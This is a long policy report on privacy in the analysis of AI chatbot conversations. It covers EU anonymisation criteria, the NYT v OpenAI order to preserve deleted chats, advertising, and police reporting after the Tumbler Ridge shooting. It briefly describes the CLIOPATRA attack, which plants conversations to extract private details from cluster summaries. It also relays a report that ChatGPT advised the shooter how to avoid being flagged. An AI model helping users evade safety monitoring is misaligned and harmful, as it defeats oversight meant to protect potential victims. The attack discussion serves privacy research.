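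The company needs a legal ground for everything it does with personal data. It can ask for consent, or it can rely on its "legitimate interests" unless the users' interests outweigh them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection regulators, gives the most detailed guidance on how this applies to aggregate results in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted on 7 July 2026. In the EDPB's view, turning personal data into anonymous data also needs a legal ground. The ground for the earlier processing normally covers this step, but only if both belong to the same activity and serve the same purpose.

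That condition is awkward for studies of chatbot use, because a company stores chats to answer users, while an economist may want to know how many of those users are looking for jobs. The GDPR allows a company to reuse data for a compatible purpose, and it treats scientific research and statistics as compatible if the company takes suitable precautions. A published university study would probably qualify more easily than an internal analysis of what keeps people subscribed. The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on scientific research in April 2026, and Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that it invited comments until 25 June.

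A company that relies on legitimate interests is in a stronger position if it anonymises the data immediately and deletes the originals. Chatbot companies usually anonymise the data immediately but keep the originals, because users expect to be able to reopen old chats.

The rules are stricter for data about health, sex life, religion and political opinions. To process such data, a company needs an additional exemption, such as explicit consent, and legitimate interests don't qualify. A random sample of a million chats is certain to include some about illness. The EDPB cites a ruling against Meta in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the stricter rules cover an entire mixed dataset if the company can't handle the sensitive parts separately. A chatbot company could try to remove the health chats first, but a model would have to read those chats to identify them. It is unclear how strictly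 regulators would apply these rules to a model that reads each chat once and keeps only a label.

Users also have a right to an explanation. The EDPB wants companies to state clearly that they will process personal data to produce anonymous data, and to avoid words such as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if someone could still identify the people in the data. The research purpose that Anthropic added to its privacy policy in July 2026 partly meets this expectation.

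### When a result counts as anonymous

Information is anonymous if it doesn't relate to a person, or if nobody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The chance of identification can be above zero as long as it is insignificant in practice.

The same information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, as the Court of Justice confirmed in September 2025 in EDPS v SRB. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments about compensation from the bank's former shareholders and creditors (CJEU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). It replaced the names with codes and passed some of the comments to a consultancy.

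Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) summarises the judgment. The comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. Whether the coded comments were personal data depended on the context, including who held them. But whether the Board had to tell the authors who would receive their data depended on its own position when it collected the comments, since it could identify the authors even if the consultancy couldn't. The case concerned a separate data protection law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data in the same way.

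Chats are also full of opinions, so they would still relate to their authors even with the names removed. If Anthropic had given the Oxford group coded chats, the chats might have been anonymous for Oxford, but Anthropic would still have had to tell users about the recipients. Sharing only clusters avoids this problem if the clusters are truly anonymous.

The EDPB proposes three criteria for deciding that:

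- **No record isolation:** the data contain no combination of details that is unique to one person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere.
- **No inference:** nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person from the data.

Data that pass all three tests are safely anonymous. If a dataset fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the company has to examine whether the failure would let anyone single out a person.

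The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, tests whether people could be identified from data by imagining a "motivated intruder". Anthropic, whose threat model borrows both sets of tests, describes the intruder as a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any publicly available resource. The EDPB's list of people to consider also includes partners, friends, neighbours, rogue employees and cybercriminals. Partners and friends are relevant to chatbot data because they may already know most of what someone told a chatbot.

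The EDPB's criteria could still change, since it was accepting comments until 30 October 2026. The EU was also still discussing amendments to the GDPR in July 2026, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the talks had touched on the definition of personal data, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz. A narrower definition could put more of the analysis outside the GDPR.

### Testing a cluster description

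Suppose a company publishes a cluster of 400 chats called "Help self-employed people work out which expenses they can deduct". The description has no details that point to one person or could be matched with other records. A reader might guess that a self-employed neighbour has asked about expenses, but only from the habits of a large group. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which someone reads that green is a popular colour and concludes that Connor likes green, although the statement isn't about Connor.

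A second cluster has 60 chats and the description "Advise pregnant women with epilepsy on medication, including a 34-year-old teacher in a small coastal town". It fails all three criteria despite its size. The details probably fit only one woman, and a colleague could match them to her pregnancy announcement on social media and so learn that she has epilepsy.

Clio's summarising model should have left out such details, and a human reviewer would probably notice them. The CLIOPATRA attack's descriptions are a harder case. The EDPB doesn't count an inference as successful if it is right about one employee's salary but nobody can tell which employee. With Claude models, the cautious attacker was right every time they answered, so they could tell which answers were correct. This seems to fail the third criterion.

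The same attacker was right only about half the time against Urania at an epsilon of 25. The EDPB asks whether an inference is reliable enough for someone to treat the person differently, but it doesn't give a percentage. An employer deciding between two candidates might act on an inference without being certain of it.

The EDPB also suggests comparing what can be inferred from the results with and without a person's records. If an inference works only when the records are included, it relies on that person's data. Differential privacy limits how much the results can differ between these two cases, so a company that uses it with a small epsilon has evidence to show regulators that it couldn't get from Clio.

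Anthropic mainly argues that planting conversations takes far more effort than it is worth. The EDPB warns against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, which is hard to measure and can change, but it allows a company to weigh the value of the information against the cost of getting it. Anthropic can therefore cite the difficulty of the attack, but not a belief that nobody would try it. The attack may also become easier, since the EDPB expects AI agents to make identification cheaper, and it recommends that companies periodically reassess anonymous data. A company can stop using a risky cluster but can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

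If even one person in a dataset is identifiable, the GDPR covers the whole dataset unless the company handles the anonymous parts separately. This is fairly easy with clusters, because before publication the company can remove any that could identify someone.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The most important US dispute over stored chats came from a copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over their use of its articles. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that a dozen similar cases were joined in April 2025 before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence, and OpenAI was routinely deleting some of them.

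Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. In January 2025 she asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. The company objected that many privacy laws give people a right to deletion. In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) noted on 13 May that OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would preserve such chats without an order. She ordered it to keep all output data that it would otherwise delete, whether because a user had asked or because a privacy law might require it.

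The order covered people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It didn't cover Enterprise or Edu customers, or API customers with a zero-retention agreement. It therefore applied to sensitive chats that people deleted from personal accounts, such as one about a miscarriage.

OpenAI had promised to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it had to keep them for legal or security reasons. Keeping them under the court order therefore didn't strictly break the promise, although few users would have expected the exception to apply to almost everyone at once. It conflicted more directly with the GDPR's principles of collecting no more data than necessary and keeping it no longer than necessary. A US court order also doesn't count as a "legal obligation" under the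 GDPR, because the obligation must come from EU or member-state law.

OpenAI appealed, but on 26 June Judge Stein refused to change the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the remaining chats would understate the infringement, just as withdrawals can bias a mental health study.

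In October 2025, the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve chats, with effect from 26 September. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep what it had already saved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. By 26 September, Europeans' deleted chats had been subject to the order for about four and a half months. OpenAI also agreed to keep saving output from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed websites, wherever the users were.

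In October 2025, OpenAI said it still held the saved data from April to September of that year. It said only a small legal and security team could open the data, and that it would not give it to the Times or the court "at this time".

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. They first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the 20 million were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business and API customers.

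OpenAI then wanted to search the sample and give the publishers only the relevant conversations. On 7 November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million chats after removing identifying details. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) of 24 November, OpenAI objected that the publishers accepted that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with their claims of copying. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones.

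OpenAI also argued that the order went further than one in a case against Anthropic, which had to produce five million pairs of prompts and answers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* recounts OpenAI's argument that a whole conversation reveals more than a single exchange does. This is a strong point, because people often explain their circumstances over several messages.

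Judge Wang refused to reconsider on 2 December, and Judge Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) lists the three protections she had found sufficient: reducing the number of chats from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting by court order how the parties could use the evidence. She also reasoned that chats with no trace of the publishers' articles could matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission.

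If OpenAI had searched the chats itself, it would have protected users' privacy better, but the publishers would have had to trust their opponent's search terms. Companies that publish only aggregate results ask their readers for the same trust. An independent expert could have run the search for both sides but would have needed access to the chats.

The court weighed privacy against the value of the evidence and didn't have to decide whether the chats were anonymous under European law. Many probably weren't, because a long conversation without a name can still reveal a person's job, town and illness, and the EDPB regards detailed records about individuals as the easiest kind to re-identify.

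OpenAI says in its running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, that it has complied with the order. It says it masked private information and set controls to stop the Times from copying or printing chats that aren't directly relevant.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats. These dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the chats as "recently discovered" and reports that the two sides would discuss privacy protections in a confidential meeting.

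OpenAI has since used the first sample as evidence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes a filing of 23 October in which the company says its expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI adds that the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates. The figure is a claim by one side in the case, and it depends on how much matching text counts as copying. Chats from before the filter could show a higher rate.

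By November 2026 both sides had asked Judge Stein to rule without a trial. He had not yet decided whether training on the articles was fair use, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

### Laws that require companies to watch for harm

A few newer laws require companies to look for certain harms before any legal dispute begins. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or intent to harm themselves. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for such situations. From July 2027, these operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, without including personal information. Both laws concern chatbots that act as companions, so how far they apply to general assistants is debatable.

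The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. If two chatbots each have 100 users in crisis, and one recognises 90 of them and the other 30, the worse chatbot will have a third as many referrals. To find the missed cases, a company would have to have a separate model or human readers check a random sample of chats.

The EU's AI Act places a broader duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, they have had to track serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, and report them to the authorities. Conversation analysis can help find warning signs, but it will miss most of these incidents.

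### What short retention costs

Deleting chats quickly limits what a hacker, an employee or a litigant can obtain, but it also prevents a company from investigating faults it discovers late. Suppose a model released in May sometimes encourages people to stop taking prescribed medicine, and the company learns of this in September. If it keeps chats for only 30 days, it can measure how often this happens now, but not when it began or whether an update in July made it worse. Anthropic had a milder form of this problem when it compared disempowerment over a year and had to rely on rated chats.

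A company has several partial remedies:

- It can keep the results of its regular classifiers, which the GDPR doesn't restrict if they are anonymous. These answer only questions that someone had already thought to ask.
- It can keep the old model and have it answer recent chats, as OpenAI does with unreleased models. This could show that the old model had the fault, but OpenAI's replays have sometimes given badly wrong estimates of how common a fault is.
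- It can keep a small sample for longer, from users who agree to this. Researchers could ask new questions about it, but the volunteers may not be typical.

The third is the most useful for finding faults that nobody anticipated, and a sample of a few hundred thousand chats would be enough to find all but the rarest. The GDPR allows longer storage for scientific research if the company protects the data, but the company would struggle to justify keeping everything in case it proves useful.

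A stored sample can also be used as evidence in court. The publishers obtained chats from as far back as December 2022 because OpenAI still had them. A company that asks users to contribute chats to a research sample should therefore tell them that a court could order it to hand those chats over. It should also delete the links between chats and accounts as soon as the study no longer needs them.

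## How safety analysis can turn into surveillance, advertising and state access

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum group sizes and the auditor and keeps the link between conversations and accounts (Tamkin et al., 2024). Enforcement needs all of these changes. Suppose a dozen accounts send Claude 300 requests for threatening messages to one journalist. A minimum number of accounts could remove the cluster, and the auditor would remove it if the description identified the journalist. Even if the cluster survived, staff couldn't ban anyone without knowing which accounts sent the requests.

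This ability also creates a risk of function creep, the use of data or tools for purposes beyond the one that justified them. Software that can find the accounts behind a spam campaign could also find people organising a strike. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has used Clio this way.

### Anthropic's limits since 2024

| Limit stated in 2024 | What Anthropic has said or done since |
|---|---|
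| Only a small number of authorised staff can see results linked to accounts | Its help page on Clio repeats this |
| No automatic bans based only on clusters | The 2024 announcement added "at this time", and the help page doesn't mention bans |
| Clio doesn't support analysis by geography | The Economic Index has compared Claude use across countries and US states since September 2025 |

The limit on automatic bans protects people whose conversations end up in the wrong cluster. At the 3% error rate from the 2024 tests, banning every account in a cluster of 1,000 conversations from different people could wrongly remove about 30 users.

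The geographical comparisons don't identify anyone, and it is unclear whether the safety version of Clio uses location. But people who relied on the 2024 statement could reasonably have believed that Anthropic wouldn't break down their conversations by place.

Anthropic's use of Clio for safety investigations also covers more people than the published research does. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic runs it on some API traffic for these investigations, but excludes customers with zero-retention agreements.

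Research can also lead to enforcement. When a study reveals rule-breaking, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team as standard practice. These data don't identify accounts, but the team could use them to decide what to look for in an account-linked run. Someone whose chat was in a study of how people work with AI could therefore come under review because of a pattern the study found. This is a reasonable use of evidence of serious abuse, but it means the research and safety systems aren't fully separate.

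### Advertising

Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise content and advertising. Someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups and advertisements for boots. Meta said it wouldn't choose advertisements based on conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. The policy didn't initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

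OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said that:

- advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers;
- advertisers would not see users' chats, and OpenAI would not sell them users' data;
- users could turn off personalisation;
- advertisements would not appear near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

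Anthropic said the same month that it would keep Claude free of advertising.

A company can't use aggregate analysis to choose an advertisement for a particular person, because the analysis removes the link to that person. The company can target advertisements without clustering, but it needs software that labels each user's chats, much as a predefined classifier does, or that matches an advertisement to the current message.

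Aggregate results could still help a company decide which advertisements to sell. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT had a topic for products people can buy, and an advertising team would find the figure for that topic useful. There is no evidence that OpenAI ran the study for this purpose.

Sensitive subjects are hard to exclude because a classifier has to recognise them, and any health conversation it misses could be used for advertising. Some ordinary requests are also revealing, such as a request for help furnishing a nursery, which may suggest a pregnancy.

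Advertisers can learn about a user's chats without seeing them. If a lender's advertisement appears only beside conversations about debt, the lender can infer that anyone who clicks on it was probably discussing debt. Applying differential privacy to published studies wouldn't prevent this, because the information comes from the click.

A more serious fear is that companies will target people according to their mood. OpenAI already has classifiers that look for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and a company could use similar labels to find lonely people when they are easiest to persuade. There is no public evidence that any chatbot company does this.

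### The account OpenAI banned but didn't report

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that the company sends conversations to a small team of reviewers when it detects users planning to harm others. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may tell the police. It said it was not reporting self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. On the news site Futurism, Al-Sibai described people as "incensed" by the policy.

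OpenAI later faced the opposite criticism, for not reporting a user to the police. In June 2025 its automated system flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the user had described scenes of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't report it because it saw no credible and imminent planning.

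On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people and herself. According to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026), the victims were her mother and stepbrother, a teaching assistant and five students aged 12 to 13. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, said the company would report the shooter's first account if it discovered it today. OpenAI had loosened its reporting criteria some months earlier because people planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, means and timing. O'Leary also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

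OpenAI detected the account by screening individual accounts, not through the kind of aggregate analysis that Anthropic and others publish. The screening required automated reading, but stored records were enough for the information OpenAI gave police after the shooting. The original failure, if it was one, came after the software had flagged the account and people had reviewed it.

OpenAI denies claims that its global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). British Columbia has also sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

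A later article, CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026), describes a report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to avoid being flagged. If this is accurate, the chatbot's answers were at fault too. Conversation analysis could count answers that help people evade the company's safeguards without identifying any user.

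### The argument for reporting more people

Police had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns, and OpenAI knew about the violent chats, but neither had the other's information. A report from OpenAI might have led the police to treat the earlier visits differently, though no one can know whether they would have prevented the attack. But once a company has read an alarming conversation, passing on a serious warning adds little intrusion and could save several lives.

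The difficulty is that a policy has to apply to everyone the software flags. Suppose that 80 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are planning an attack, and the classifier flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. Reviewers then report 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms.

| | Planning an attack | Not planning one |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 80 | About 800 million |
| Flagged by the classifier | 72 | 800,000 |
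| Reported to the police | 65 | 8,000 |

These figures are invented, but they show why more reporting could do serious harm. Fewer than 1% of the reports would be about someone planning an attack, and most of the other 8,000 people could face police attention because of a novel, a joke or an angry message. If reviewers wrongly reported only 0.1% of the false alarms, they would make 800 mistaken reports, and about 7.5% of all reports would be right. A visit from armed police can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

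Better evidence reduces mistakes but requires more surveillance. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that some risks appear only over a long conversation or across several. OpenAI's reviewers consider a user's behaviour over time, and the company tries to stop banned users from opening new accounts. To do this, a company has to link a person's conversations and keep some information about the people it bans.

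OpenAI has also widened the range of people it may contact. Since autumn 2025, if it detects signs of acute distress in a teenager, it may notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's. In April 2026 it said it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact for it to alert. Both are easier to defend than calling the police because the family or the user has set up the contact.

Canadian ministers threatened to legislate if OpenAI didn't change its safety protocols, The Logic reports. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess whether any message it had flagged in the past year should be referred to the national police. The request would have applied a looser standard to people whom reviewers had already decided not to report.

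CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, objects that restricting access to chatbots would leave a gap in the law about what companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour. It describes reported talks about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. Their review could make decisions more consistent and less dependent on one company's interests, but more people would read the chats.

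### Warrants, subpoenas and emergencies

A government can also ask for chats that no safety system has flagged. In the United States, police can often get account details with a subpoena but usually need a search warrant for the content of messages. OpenAI (2025) also allows disclosure to the police without legal process if it believes in good faith that the data are necessary to prevent someone's death or serious injury. The rules also depend on where a user lives, because OpenAI's Irish company serves the European Economic Area and Switzerland under Irish law.

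Police who already have a suspect need only the stored chats and a way to find that person's account. Conversation analysis makes a greater difference when they have no suspect and want to find people who discussed a particular topic. Police have done something similar with search engines. After a fatal arson in Denver in 2020, they used a warrant to make Google look for people who had searched for the address, and Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the evidence in 2023.

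A keyword search can find an address, but it would miss many conversations about a topic such as helping undocumented migrants, because people describe it in different words. Account-linked clustering groups messages by meaning, so it could produce a much fuller list of names. No government is publicly known to have ordered an AI company to use clustering this way, but civil society experts whom Anthropic consulted about Clio raised concerns about government access to data early on.

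OpenAI and Anthropic both publish counts of government requests. The counts would be more informative if they separated requests about named users from requests about everyone who discussed a subject, and gave the number of accounts each type covered. Counts of requests also leave out reports a company makes on its own initiative. O'Leary committed OpenAI to "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", which should include how many people it reports and how many reports prove mistaken.

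### Which safeguards would hold

Keeping research and safety systems separate helps prevent casual misuse by employees. But Anthropic's two versions of Clio differ mainly in their privacy steps and in who can see the results. A manager with enough authority could approve a new use without needing a new system, so the protection depends on the access rules.

Written limits on how a company may use conversation data let users and journalists notice when it breaks them. These limits are weak if the company can rewrite them, and wording such as "at this time" suggests that it might. A limit in a contract or in law is stronger, but even that may not prevent a court from ordering the company to hand over data it still holds.

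Deletion protects against later demands for data, but it also destroys evidence. OpenAI was able to give the police information about the Tumbler Ridge account eight months after banning it only because it had kept some records. A sensible compromise is to delete ordinary chats quickly and keep for a fixed time the few that human reviewers have found seriously dangerous.

Imperial College London's audit covered only the less risky research version of Clio, and Anthropic states that the threat model behind it doesn't cover the company's internal use of the tool. An audit of the safety version would need logs of who ran each search, what they were looking for, how many accounts they opened and what happened to the users.

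Regulators may struggle to get this kind of information. In February 2026, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies and its interactions with the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and, in September, ordered the company to produce the information. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a court to review the order.

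End-to-end encryption can't protect chatbot conversations in the way it protects messages between two people, because the company's model has to process the readable text to answer it. Sealed hardware of the kind Google has used for aggregate analysis comes closer to that protection. If chats were readable only inside that hardware, and the code released only noisy totals, neither an advertising team nor a police force could use the system to get a list of names.

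Safety staff couldn't trace a spam network or a planned attack with it either, unless the code included an exception for them. Outsiders could at least inspect that exception if the company published the code and let them verify that the hardware was running it. Adding a new purpose would then require changing the published code, which is harder to hide than a change to staff permissions.
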